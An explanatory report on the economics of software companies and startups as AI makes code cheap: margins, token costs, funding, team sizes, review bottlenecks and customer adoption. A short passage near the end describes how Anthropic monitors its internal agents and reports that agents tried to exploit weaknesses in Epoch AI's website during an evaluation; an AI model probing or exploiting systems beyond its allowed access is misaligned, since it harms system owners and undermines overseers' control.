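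Here *a* is the price at which nobody would buy. If every seller's cost falls by $1, the sum falls by *n* dollars, and the price falls by *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) dollars. If only one seller's cost falls by $1, the price falls by 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) dollars.

| Number of sellers | Share of the saving passed on if every seller saves | Share passed on if only one seller saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
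| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

When the list price of tokens falls, every company benefits, so customers should eventually get most of the savings. A company keeps more of the savings that its rivals can't copy. Rajaram gives several examples. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, found that an agent was writing the same database query every morning, so it replaced that step with ordinary code, which needs no tokens. Silvia, a personal finance company, runs its own models on its own hardware and says work that cost $5,000 on a frontier model now costs about 97% less.

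Savings like Silvia's take engineers. At $200,000 a year, an engineer who cuts a token bill by 97% pays for their own salary only if the bill was more than about $206,000. And rivals can often copy the idea. On Vercel, a platform where developers run their software, more than a quarter of the money spent on AI models already went to open-weight models by October, because companies test a new process on a frontier model and then move it to a cheaper one. (Rajaram is an investor in Vercel.)

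Real software companies don't all sell the same product, which is the best reason to expect some of them to hold their prices. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026) lists ten advantages of established companies, including their customers' data, their sales channels and the cost of switching. Suppose a customer pays $10,000 a year for a product that holds all its records, and a rival offers an equivalent one for $8,000. If moving the records and retraining staff costs $5,000, the customer would need two and a half years to recover that cost, and many won't switch. The established company could keep its whole token saving as long as the price gap stays about that size.

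AI may also make switching easier. If agents could do the move for $1,000, the customer would recover the cost in six months. Data that the customer can export would then do little to protect the seller. Security approvals and a long record of reliable service are harder to move, and new rivals need time to build them up.

The evidence from 2026 is somewhere between the two cases. Application companies kept some of the savings, since their margins on AI products rose, but these margins are still nearly 30 points below those of ordinary software. Customers have probably gained most from better products and heavier use, which gross margins and price indexes don't measure.

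### Established software companies

Shares in software companies fell sharply in early 2026 as investors worried that AI would damage the companies' existing business. In a February note, PitchBook advised investors to reassess every software position, warning especially about products that charge by the seat or only provide a convenient interface to other systems. It also advised lenders to rewrite loan agreements to include a trigger for when a borrower's gross margin falls below 60%. The illustrative company's margin would fall below that level as soon as it added its assistant, and would rise back above it if token prices halved.

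One fear is that if coding takes less labour, a small startup can copy features that once took a large team. But established companies can use the same tools and already have customers to sell to. *AI and the Future of Software*, from BCG, a consulting firm that advises such companies, suggests that new AI products with gross margins of 50% to 60% could make their contracts 1.5 to 2 times as large. A $10,000 contract at an 81% margin yields $8,100 of gross profit. If it grows to $15,000 and the extra $5,000 has a 55% margin, the overall margin falls to 72%, but gross profit rises by about a third, to $10,850.

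Customers might also build their own tools. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a year for software and uses a small part of it that an engineer could rebuild in 400 hours, with a fifth as much work each year to maintain it. At the rates used earlier for an engineer with a coding agent, the cost looks like this:

| | Build | Maintain, per year | Saving on the subscription, per year | Years to recover the cost |
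|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $40,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 20 |
| With AI | $11,200 | $2,240 | $7,760 | 1.4 |

Coding agents make it reasonable for customers to build their own replacement when they need only a narrow tool. The 400 hours is just 1% of what the illustrative company's 20 engineers work in a year, and a customer who uses most of the product would have to rebuild and maintain far more, with nobody to share the cost. The seller could also lower its price. Cutting five engineers, as in the earlier example, would pay for a discount of nearly 10%.

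The risk to seat revenue depends on how many jobs customers cut. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of organisations that use AI, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their total employment in the coming year. A year earlier, 32% had expected this, about double the share that then reported a decline. So seat revenue may fall more slowly than customers' forecasts suggest. The decline could still be severe for some products. In ICONIQ's survey, software companies are shrinking their customer support and administrative teams while hiring more engineers and salespeople, which is bad for companies that sell support software by the seat.

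Revenue figures since then suggest that software companies are changing what they sell, with no sign yet of a collapse. ICONIQ's executives expect AI products to grow from 32% to 42% of revenue in 2026. The share from older products would then fall from 68% to 58%, so a company's revenue from them would shrink unless its total revenue grew by more than 17%. At a company growing 10%, it would shrink by about 6%. Some of the AI revenue is therefore probably money that the same customers used to spend on the older products.

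Strong data companies have done better. Databricks, which stores and analyses companies' data, had gross margins above 80% in early 2026, and its existing customers were spending over 40% more than a year before, according to PitchBook. Databricks benefits directly when companies build AI products, so its results are weak evidence about a typical seller of office software.

Steady revenue doesn't prove that investors were wrong to sell, because share prices depend on profits many years ahead. A simple formula values a company at:

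value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − long-run growth rate)

If investors require a 10% return and expect profits to grow 5% a year forever, they will pay 20 times next year's profit. If they expect only 3% growth, they will pay 14.3 times, and the share price falls 29% even though next year's profit is the same. Investors can't tell from a few good quarters which growth rate is right. Renewals are better evidence, because customers who have decided to leave often keep paying until their contracts end.

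## How much money does it take to start and grow a software company?

In the earlier example, a customer with an engineer and a coding agent could build a narrow tool for $11,200 instead of $40,000. A founder could build the first version of a product just as cheaply. That matters a lot to a new company, because most of its costs before the first customers pay are for people's time. But a company with AI in its product has to buy more tokens as it wins more customers. Startups now employ far fewer people at each stage than they did a few years ago, but they raise more money and don't seem to spend less.

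### An experiment with 515 startups

The best evidence on the cost of starting a software company comes from a randomised experiment that Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning report in *Mapping AI into Production*. They ran it in autumn 2025 in an online accelerator at the business school INSEAD. An accelerator is a short programme that trains new companies and introduces them to investors.

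Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes an experiment in which 515 startups each received about $25,000 of credits and software from OpenAI, Google Cloud and others, plus three hours of technical training a week. The two groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group learned standard entrepreneurship, such as how to describe their target customers. The other 255 studied how companies had reorganised their work around AI. For example, a single product manager at Gamma could release new features without an engineering team, and Ranger, which tests other companies' software, automated so much of the work that it could put off raising venture capital.

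Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their plan for *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* in advance. They sorted the startups by continent, by progress so far (revenue, investment and a launched product) and by how many uses of AI they already had. A computer then split each batch at random, so neither group was likely to start out with most of the successful companies.

| | Startups that studied the AI cases, compared with the control group |
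|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (2.7 extra) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of launching a product | 4.7 percentage points higher |
| Chance of winning paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less ($220,000) |
| Demand for labour | no change |

The researchers call the obstacle the mapping problem, because a company first has to work out which parts of its work AI can improve. Founders in the control group tended to use AI for whatever task was in front of them, such as drafting an email. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales messages, but differed in their use of it for product development, strategy and operations. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services startup that replaced its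 dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collector with a sequence of AI modules.

Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Over 2.7 uses, that compounds to about 1.9 times the revenue. This matches the workshops' overall effect, but it is not separate evidence, because the method in effect divides the workshops' effect on revenue by their effect on the number of uses. The method also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding uses. If the cases also taught founders to choose better customers, the 26% is too high.

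Most of the extra revenue went to the startups that earned the most. Suppose each group has 100 startups, and in the control group 90 earn $1,000 and 10 earn $20,000, for a total of $290,000. If the workshops raised only the top 10 startups' revenue, to $46,100 each, the treated group would earn $551,000, or 1.9 times as much, but the typical startup would earn the same as in the control group. In reality, startups at all levels benefited somewhat, but the largest gains were at the 90th percentile and above.

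*The Mapping Problem*, a post that the blogger thinkingaides wrote partly with AI, points to a chart in the paper in which slightly fewer treated startups had any revenue (46.6% against 48.1%). If the chart is right, the revenue gain came from bigger sales at startups that had some. That is hard to reconcile with the 11-point gain in paying customers, unless some of those customers had signed up but not yet paid. The startups that were ahead at the start didn't gain more than the others, so nobody could have picked the winners from their earlier progress.

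### How much less capital?

The treated founders sought $220,000 less than the control group, which implies that they wanted about $337,000 on average and the control group about $557,000. The difference is roughly one engineer's annual pay.

However, the registered plan measured demand for capital by how much founders expected to raise, and demand for labour by the kinds of skills they expected to hire, so neither is a measure of spending. The treated founders had also just studied companies like Ranger that delayed raising venture capital, so some of them may have been repeating the lesson. If they planned to fill as many roles as the control group, the saving can't have come mainly from payroll. They may have expected customers to cover more of their costs, which would make sense with higher revenue.

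The experiment shows what founders gain from ideas about where to use AI. It doesn't show how much money AI itself saves, because the control group had the same models and training. The saving compared with a startup that had no AI could be much larger.

The programme also lasted only about ten weeks, and doubling a small early revenue is much easier than doubling $10 million. Founders of tiny startups can reorganise their work over a weekend, so the same workshops might do little for a company with 50 employees. thinkingaides adds that the study counted tasks but not mistakes. In one startup, an AI agent acted as a clinical affairs specialist and planned medical trials, apparently without an expert checking the plans. Errors in such plans could take years to show up. Kim and colleagues planned to check which startups were still operating six months after the programme, and the study's registered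 end date is 30 December 2026.

### Are more people starting companies?

If starting a company has become cheaper, more people should be doing it. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, tested this with US data from 2020 to 2024. They estimated each industry's exposure to AI from how often people used Claude for the kinds of tasks its workers do. They then compared industries above and below the median exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

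The number of new firms rose about 20% more in the exposed industries. In government records of business applications, the gap was only 3.8%. Those records group industries into about 20 broad sectors that each mix exposed and unexposed industries, so they probably understate the effect, though the 20% estimate may be somewhat high.

The extra firms were small, and entry by firms above the usual starting size didn't change. Startups on Crunchbase, a database of young companies, averaged 4.6 employees at the end of their first year. Exposed startups had nearly 25% fewer employees than they otherwise would have, or about one person fewer. At the illustrative company's average pay, that saves the founder $170,000 a year, a large amount for a team with only three or four other people.

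Total employment at firms less than two years old rose by 7.4% in exposed industries, and average pay there rose by about 5%. The rise in employment doesn't quite fit the other figures, because 20% more firms with 25% fewer staff each would employ 10% fewer people in total (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). This is probably because the 25% figure comes from technology startups on Crunchbase, while the others cover new firms of every kind. So new technology startups may not have added jobs, even though new firms as a whole did.

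Technology companies laid off many people in 2022 and 2023, and some of them may have started companies because they had no job. Bena and colleagues found little sign of this in founders' careers. Founders mostly came from companies that were still growing, and they had earned about as much as other founders. The number of new companies also grew most outside the venture capital centres of California, Massachusetts and New York, which fits the idea that founders need less outside money, though remote work could also explain this for software companies.

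*AI as "Co-founder"* found a similar pattern in China, using more than 12 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024. It compared areas of about 5 square kilometres where someone had filed an AI patent before 2020 with other areas of that size in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the areas with AI patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others, which adds up to 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in China. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and fewer large ones registered. Areas with many patents in other fields showed no comparable rise, so general inventiveness doesn't explain the increase.

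In that study, a small firm has registered capital under 1 million yuan, about $140,000. Registered capital is what the owners promise to put in, which can be very different from what the company spends. The fall in the number of shareholders per firm is probably better evidence that founders needed less money from other people.

More founders are also starting alone. *Solo Founders Report 2025*, by Walker and Shad, describes a 13-point rise in the share of solo founders in about five years, which Walker attributes partly to technology that makes it cheaper to start a company. Walker's *Seed stage or solo founders?* reports that over a third of the founders who incorporated through Carta in the first half of 2025 were on their own. Solo founders can still hire staff, so their companies are not necessarily one-person companies. Investors seem less keen on solo founders, who receive a smaller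 share of early investment even as their numbers grow, according to CED's *What Seed Looks Like Now* (2026).

### Smaller teams, bigger rounds

Startups usually raise venture capital in stages, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on, and sell a share of the company each time. The amounts below are medians for software companies in the first half of 2026, from Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*. The team sizes are averages for startups generally, from Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* and, for the first two rows, *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* by the venture capital firm Sierra Ventures.

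| Round | Median raised | Average team at its recent peak | Average team now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1M | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| Series A | $14.4M | 25.9 | 16.8 |
| Series B | $25M | 53 | 45 |
| Series D | $63M | about 185 | 131 |

The median seed-stage team is smaller still, at four people. At $170,000 each, they cost $680,000 a year, so $4.1 million would pay them for six years. Most founders intend to spend a round much faster than that, on new staff, tokens and marketing.

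The size of a round depends on investors as well as on costs. The amount raised is the company's valuation times the share that investors buy, so selling 18% of a company valued at $80 million raises $14.4 million. If investors bid the valuation up to $100 million, the same 18% raises $18 million, even if the company's costs haven't changed. The 95th-percentile valuation for seed-stage startups rose from $72.2 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $200.4 million a year later.

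American startups raised $42 billion in Series A rounds from January to October 2026, 60% more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026). The number of rounds stayed near 1,200 a year, or about 1,000 in ten months, so the average round was about $42 million. That is nearly three times Carta's median for software companies, largely because a few very large rounds pull the average up.

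Roseanne Wincek, a co-founder of the venture firm Renegade Partners, told Chittum that startups cost more to run because computing and skilled people have become expensive. She said that investors have more money than ever, and that a startup now needs about $1 million of annual recurring revenue to raise a decent seed round, which used to be enough for a Series A. Cheaper coding may have raised that requirement, since a working product no longer sets a founder apart. If so, founders can build a first product with less money but have to get much further before anyone invests. Wincek made an exception for founders who have worked at famous companies, who she said can raise very large rounds with only a presentation.

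Gupta and colleagues' finding that exposed startups raised venture capital more often also suggests that AI hasn't made founders lose interest in outside money. Tight funding may also have helped to shrink teams, as Walker notes in *Is AI Reducing Startup Hiring?*

### Are tokens replacing payroll?

Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, says that AI-native companies spend as much as ever or more, even with fewer employees, as their spending shifts from payroll to tokens. On the podcast *A Product Market Fit Show*, Walker said that many people had expected AI companies to spend a lot less money, but "we're not seeing that".

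A typical Series A startup has 9.1 fewer people than at the peak, which saves about $1.5 million a year at $170,000 per person. That is about $7,700 a month for each of the 16.8 people who remain. Among firms on Ramp, the top 10% spend about $800 per employee per month on AI, and the top 1% spend about $10,200. Tokens could use up the whole saving only at a few very heavy users, most of which probably have AI in their product. Other startups must be spending the rest on something else, such as marketing or higher pay.

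When tokens only help engineers do their work, they cost far less than the payroll they replace. In the earlier example, $42,000 of tokens did the work of five engineers who cost $1 million.

Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, expects this to change. The post compares AI spending per engineer with $224,000, the yearly cost of a senior engineer including benefits. In June, the top 1% of firms spent about $89,000 a year, or 40% of that, while the median firm spent $137. Tunguz then sets out three scenarios:

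| Scenario | AI spending as a share of an engineer's cost, 2026 | 2029 | Dollars per engineer, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear: tokens keep getting cheaper and companies ration them | 40% | 41% | $106,000 |
| Base: growth at the top 1% slows down | 40% | 140% | $363,000 |
| Bull: other companies catch up with Anthropic | 40% | 230% | $596,000 |

Tunguz chose these percentages, so the scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts derived from data. Ramp's $89,000 figure is per employee, not per engineer, and includes tokens that customers use.

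The bull case depends on Anthropic spending 2.3 times as much on computing as on staff. The ratio in the company's filings is similar, about 2.8 for the first half of 2026 ($8.9 billion on computing and $3.15 billion on staff). But Anthropic uses that computing to train models and run them for customers, and very little of it goes to its own engineers, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much computing other companies' engineers will need.

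Some analysts predict that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028, according to *Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone* (Hale, 2026). Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, or at most $3,000 a year. To match a salary of $224,000, that would have to rise 75-fold, or almost ninefold in each of the next two years. Spending by Ramp's customers grew 13-fold in the year to January 2026, but it has barely grown since the summer. The forecast is much more plausible for the top 1%, whose October spending was equivalent to about $122,000 a year per employee and would need to rise by only 83%.

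### Cutting a token bill and cutting a payroll

Tokens and salaries carry different risks for a founder, even when they cost the same. Suppose two startups each have $2.4 million in the bank and spend $200,000 a month, so their money will last 12 months. One spends $180,000 on people and $20,000 on tokens. The other spends $100,000 on each. Both then sell less than expected and need to cut their spending to $120,000 a month.

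The second startup can cut its spending in a day by capping usage and moving most of its work to a cheaper model. This takes its token bill down to $20,000, and its money now lasts 20 months. The first startup has to lay off a third of its staff, because even using no tokens would save only $20,000. If it gives them two months' pay, its money lasts 19 months, but replacing them later could take months.

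A company that cuts staff also loses what they know. An engineer who has spent two years on the billing system remembers why the company built it that way and which customers have unusual contracts. An AI agent leaves behind code and whatever notes it wrote, and it has to reread those notes for each new job. A company that cuts too many people can end up with software that nobody there understands. Resignations cause a similar problem, and good notes help in both cases.

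Spending on tokens that serve customers is harder to cut, because a worse model makes the product worse. Unlike payroll, though, it falls automatically when customers leave.

The seller can also change the terms quickly, as OpenAI did when it gave Cursor less than three months' notice. Bena and colleagues estimate that 44% of AI-native startups depend heavily on outside models and another 51% depend on them partly. Large customers can also lose flexibility by signing long contracts. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has been trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel, in return for cheaper tokens. A startup that signs one will find its token bill as hard to cut as a payroll.

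### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic, which went public in November, is an extreme case of a software company that needs a lot of capital. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The amount it raised is more than three times what all American startups raised in Series A rounds in the first ten months of the year.

Anthropic spends a small share of its revenue on serving customers. Kahn reports direct costs of $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, a gross margin of 85%, which is higher than the illustrative company's. Most of Anthropic's computing goes into research and training new models, and gross margin excludes that spending, as it excludes engineers' pay. Kahn puts computing for research at $9.7 billion, but that seems too high, because by Sacra's figures Anthropic spent only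 about $8.9 billion on all computing in those six months. The $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay. If all of the direct costs were for computing, about $6.5 billion of Sacra's total is left for other computing.

Anthropic's costs therefore look a bit like those of traditional software, with a large expense for the first copy and a small one for each additional customer. But the first copy costs billions of dollars of chip time, and it goes out of date within months.

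Anthropic also has to pay for much of its computing before it knows how many customers it will have. The original filing disclosed up to $750 billion of commitments to buy or lease computing, against about $10.8 billion of future sales already under contract. Many customers can leave with little or no notice. A week later, an updated filing raised the commitments to $895.4 billion, excluding another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That total would cover almost 23 years of computing at the third quarter's rate of spending, so the commitments make sense only if Anthropic grows a great deal.

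Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because the company rented $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Its operations still brought in a net $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year, so it is not about to run out of money.

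Few software companies will ever need this much capital. Only 1.3% of the AI-native startups that Bena and colleagues classified build core models or the infrastructure under them, and nearly all the others pay for models as they use them. Falling token prices lower those startups' costs but don't reduce Anthropic's commitments. If Anthropic had charged 10% less in the third quarter and sold the same number of tokens, its operating loss would have grown from $0.57 billion to about $2.3 billion.

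## What limits a software company once code is cheap to write?

A founder who can build a first product for a few thousand dollars still needs people to check it, connect it to customers' systems and sell it. If coding speeds up and those steps don't, finished code waits for the slowest one. In the GitHub study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, developers with every kind of AI tool made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, so something after coding held back much of the extra work.

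Engineering managers mostly say the bottleneck is now code review and unclear instructions. *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, 2026) surveyed 48 startup technology and product leaders for Madrona, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The table shows the share who said the bottleneck had moved to each step; respondents could name more than one.

| Step | Up to 50 engineers | More than 50 engineers |
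|---|---|---|
| Code review | 58% | 57% |
| Clear specifications | 62% | 35% |
| Security and compliance | 15% | 22% |
| Integrating and merging code | 12% | 17% |
| Releases and incidents | 8% | 13% |
| Automated tests | 8% | 9% |
| Debugging and monitoring | 27% | 9% |

Each column covers about 25 people, so the gap on specifications (16 of 26 against 8 of 23) could be due to chance. The review figures are similar in the two columns.

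### Reviewing and testing code

A review queue gets slow well before the reviewers run out of time. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from submitting a change to finishing its review is roughly:

days per change = 1 ÷ (changes the team can review per day − changes that arrive per day)

Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day. If 5 arrive each day, each takes about 0.2 days to get through review. If agents raise that to 9, each takes a full day, so 80% more changes make review take five times as long. At 9.5 changes a day, it takes two days.

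Better models can shorten the review queue as well as lengthen it. If AI reviewers did the routine checks and the team could then handle 14 changes a day, the wait with 9 arriving each day would fall back to 0.2 days. In the Madrona survey, the share of startups using AI for code review rose from 30% in 2025 to 71% in 2026, the biggest increase for any task. Review still ranked at or near the top of the list of bottlenecks, so AI code review has not yet caught up with AI coding.

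One limit is that people don't trust AI-written code enough to skip reading it. Dubach cites Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, in which 46% did not trust AI output and 66% named answers that were almost right as their top frustration. An almost-right answer takes a long time to check because the mistake is hard to spot. Models have improved a lot since that survey, but not enough to make checking unnecessary. In November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

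Automated tests can also slow a company down. Many companies run a large set of tests on every change before merging it, a practice called continuous integration. LeadDev's *We halved our continuous integration pipeline* (2026) describes a company that made its tests 64% faster but had to speed them up again six months later, because the number of tests, merges and AI-assisted changes had grown so much. If the 64% means that each run took 64% less time, a workload 2.8 times as large would cancel the gain. Separating the critical tests from outdated ones helped most, and it also turned around the ratio of passes to failures almost overnight.

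Agents can also take over some of this work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes getting a message at 10pm that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. The engineer would once have spent an hour investigating, but Claude traced the problem to a setting someone had switched on that morning. Although this is a single story from the company that sells the product, finding the cause of a failed test suits an agent because it can confirm its answer by rerunning the test.

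### How much faster do developers finish a whole task?

The best way to measure how much reviewing and correcting AI's work slows developers down is to time complete tasks with and without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried this twice with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

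| Experiment | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The slowdown in early 2025 is now mostly of historical interest. The later experiment covered more than 800 tasks, but METR considers its results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20.

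Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 10 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand or 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of an experiment, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier for AI enthusiasts to decline. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

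*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These estimates have the same problem of missing tasks. They also predate the rapid growth of agents in 2026, so nobody has a good controlled estimate for today's tools. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, as well as fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

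### Deciding what to build

Cheap code lets a company build its mediocre ideas as well as the best ones, which it would have built even when code was expensive. Finishing three times as much work can therefore produce much less than three times the value.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI let them work 3 times as fast but made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value. If working 3 times as fast meant finishing 3 times as many tasks, the average task was worth 47% to 67% as much as before. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but doesn't matter much to the project.

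Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more. It could see the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial.

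The experiment with 515 startups gives some causal evidence that judgment is a limit. Founders who learned where other companies used AI earned more than founders who had the same tools but not that information. However, the experiment tested ideas about how to run a company, which is not quite the same as judging what customers want.

Models are getting better at a related decision, choosing the next step in a research project. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude did at least as well 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Better models will probably help less with product decisions. Someone can often check the result of a research step within hours, but a product decision may take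 months to prove right or wrong, and the facts that would settle it are usually known only to customers. Models can still help a company build three versions and see which one customers use.

### Integration, security and maintenance

Business software has to work with the customer's existing login system, accounting records and older programs, which differ from one customer to the next. Fu and colleagues also surveyed 150 senior decision-makers at large companies about their AI pilots (small trials before a full purchase). Integration was the most common reason for a pilot to fail, followed by security and compliance, and then by difficulty proving that the product paid for itself. Failure to work as promised ranked sixth.

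Better models should make integration cheaper, because connecting two systems is mostly reading documentation, writing code and testing it. Security review is harder to speed up. A customer's security team wants to know what the software can reach and who is to blame if it leaks something, and an agent that acts by itself raises more of these questions than ordinary software.

Maintenance grows with the amount of code. In Sonar's survey, developers spent 19% of their week on it. For the illustrative company's 20 engineers, who work a combined 40,000 hours a year, that is 7,600 hours. If the company doubles its code and each line needs as much attention as before, maintenance takes another 7,600 hours a year, or 3.8 engineers. That would offset most of the five engineers saved by faster coding in the earlier example. But if agents did maintenance in a quarter of the time, the doubled code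 would need only 3,800 hours a year, half the original amount.

Nobody seems to have measured which of these cases is closer to the truth. Maintenance problems take years to appear, and large amounts of agent-written code have existed for only about a year.

### Coordination and responsibility

A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might need to talk, so the number of pairs grows faster than the team. If a company needed 15 engineers instead of 20, a 25% reduction, the number of pairs would fall 45%, from 190 to 105. Cheaper code might therefore make coordination easier rather than harder.

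Anthropic has seen something like this among its own staff. Its engineers reported moving towards managing AI systems, and one said that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often. This saves time now, but asking questions also helps junior engineers learn the system, so the company may be worse off later.

Agents need supervising too. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 of them, nearly six for every employee, doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Software screens each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of those go to a person, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*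 (2026).

People read roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. Monitoring at this scale is possible only because other programs do nearly all of it. But the monitoring is meant to catch dangerous actions, and a block rate doesn't measure whether a company's agents built the right thing.

A software company is still responsible for its agents' failures when the models improve. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer expects a person at the company to explain what happened and pay for the damage. Epoch AI describes three events in October 2026 in which agents tried to exploit weaknesses in its website during an outside evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. In a case like that, somebody has to work out who gave the agents access and who should have stopped them. For this reason alone, a careful company will keep a person in charge of important releases, even after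 the models make fewer mistakes than that person does.

### Finding customers and earning their trust

A working prototype is not yet a business, as Esposito and Zhang point out. The founder still has to find out whether anyone wants it, make it reliable, get approvals and reach buyers. In their model, the number of unfinished projects *P* changes over time like this:

change in *P* = *E* − (*ν* + *ω*) × *P*

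Here *E* is the number of new projects started per year, *ν* (nu) is the rate at which projects become finished products, and *ω* (omega) is the rate at which founders abandon them. A share *ν* ÷ (*ν* + *ω*) of projects eventually get finished. If both rates are 0.5 a year, half of all projects succeed, after an average wait of one year. If cheap code doubles the number of projects started but doesn't change either rate, the number of new products eventually doubles, but the average wait and the share of projects that fail stay the same.

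Cheap code could make selling harder, because rivals have it too. In the earlier example, a company spent $10,700 to win a customer and recovered the money in 16 months. If twice as many products competed for the same buyers and each company won half as many customers for the same spending, each customer would cost $21,400 and the company would need 32 months to recover it.

AI can write any number of sales emails, but few buyers find products that way. Among the 150 decision-makers, 41% mainly discovered AI tools through research by their own technical staff, 24% through analysts' reports, 17% through people they knew and only 7% through approaches from sellers. On the selling side, 66% of companies used AI to personalise their messages to customers, but only 10% called it their most valuable use of AI in sales and marketing. (These are large companies describing how they buy. A shop choosing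 a booking system may well respond to an advertisement.)

Companies come to trust a product mostly by using it. When companies ranked what had persuaded them to expand a pilot, 65% listed user enthusiasm among their top three factors and 61% listed executive support. A better product helps win over users, but an unknown company still has to get it in front of them. It can also lose them quickly, since 77% of buyers review their AI tools at least every six months or on a rolling basis.

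### How fast customers can adopt

Once a customer is interested, its own procedures set the pace. About half of the AI deals in the Madrona survey (52%) closed within six months of the first meeting, 31% took six to nine months and 17% took longer. This is how many pilots reached full use over a year:

| Share of pilots that went into production | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Under 25% | 35% |
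| 25% to 49% | 48% |
| 50% to 74% | 16% |
| 75% or more | 1% |

Using the midpoint of each range, the average is about a third. Some pilots should fail, since they are tests. But few failed because the product didn't work, and 74% of the companies planned to spend more on AI in the next 12 months, which suggests that buyers are willing. Madrona's investments do better if founders believe that demand exists and is only hard to reach, so the survey may make buyers look slightly too willing.

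Payment records also suggest that businesses are adopting AI slowly. In October 2026, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI, one percentage point more than in September, according to Kharazian. At that rate, the rest would take more than three and a half years to start paying. Kharazian also finds that heavy spending is not spreading much beyond technology, finance and technical services.

Agents could speed up adoption by doing the integration work, which 72% of the large companies currently give to their own staff. A software company can't do much about a customer's budget cycle or the time it takes to retrain a department. It can choose customers with fewer approvals, such as small firms, which can start using a product the day they hear about it but pay less.

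### Data

An AI assistant can answer questions about a customer's orders only if it can read the orders. The records may be spread across several systems that use different names for the same client. Better models cope well with messy records, but the customer still has to agree to let an outside company's model see them.

The evidence on data is thin. The survey of buyers didn't separate it from integration and security, though both categories probably include it. Anthropic is one clear case. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention (how long the seller keeps what customers send) among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and says Anthropic discusses them in its filing. Customers who would pay for its most capable model may hesitate if the terms let Anthropic store their text.

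### Computing capacity and suppliers

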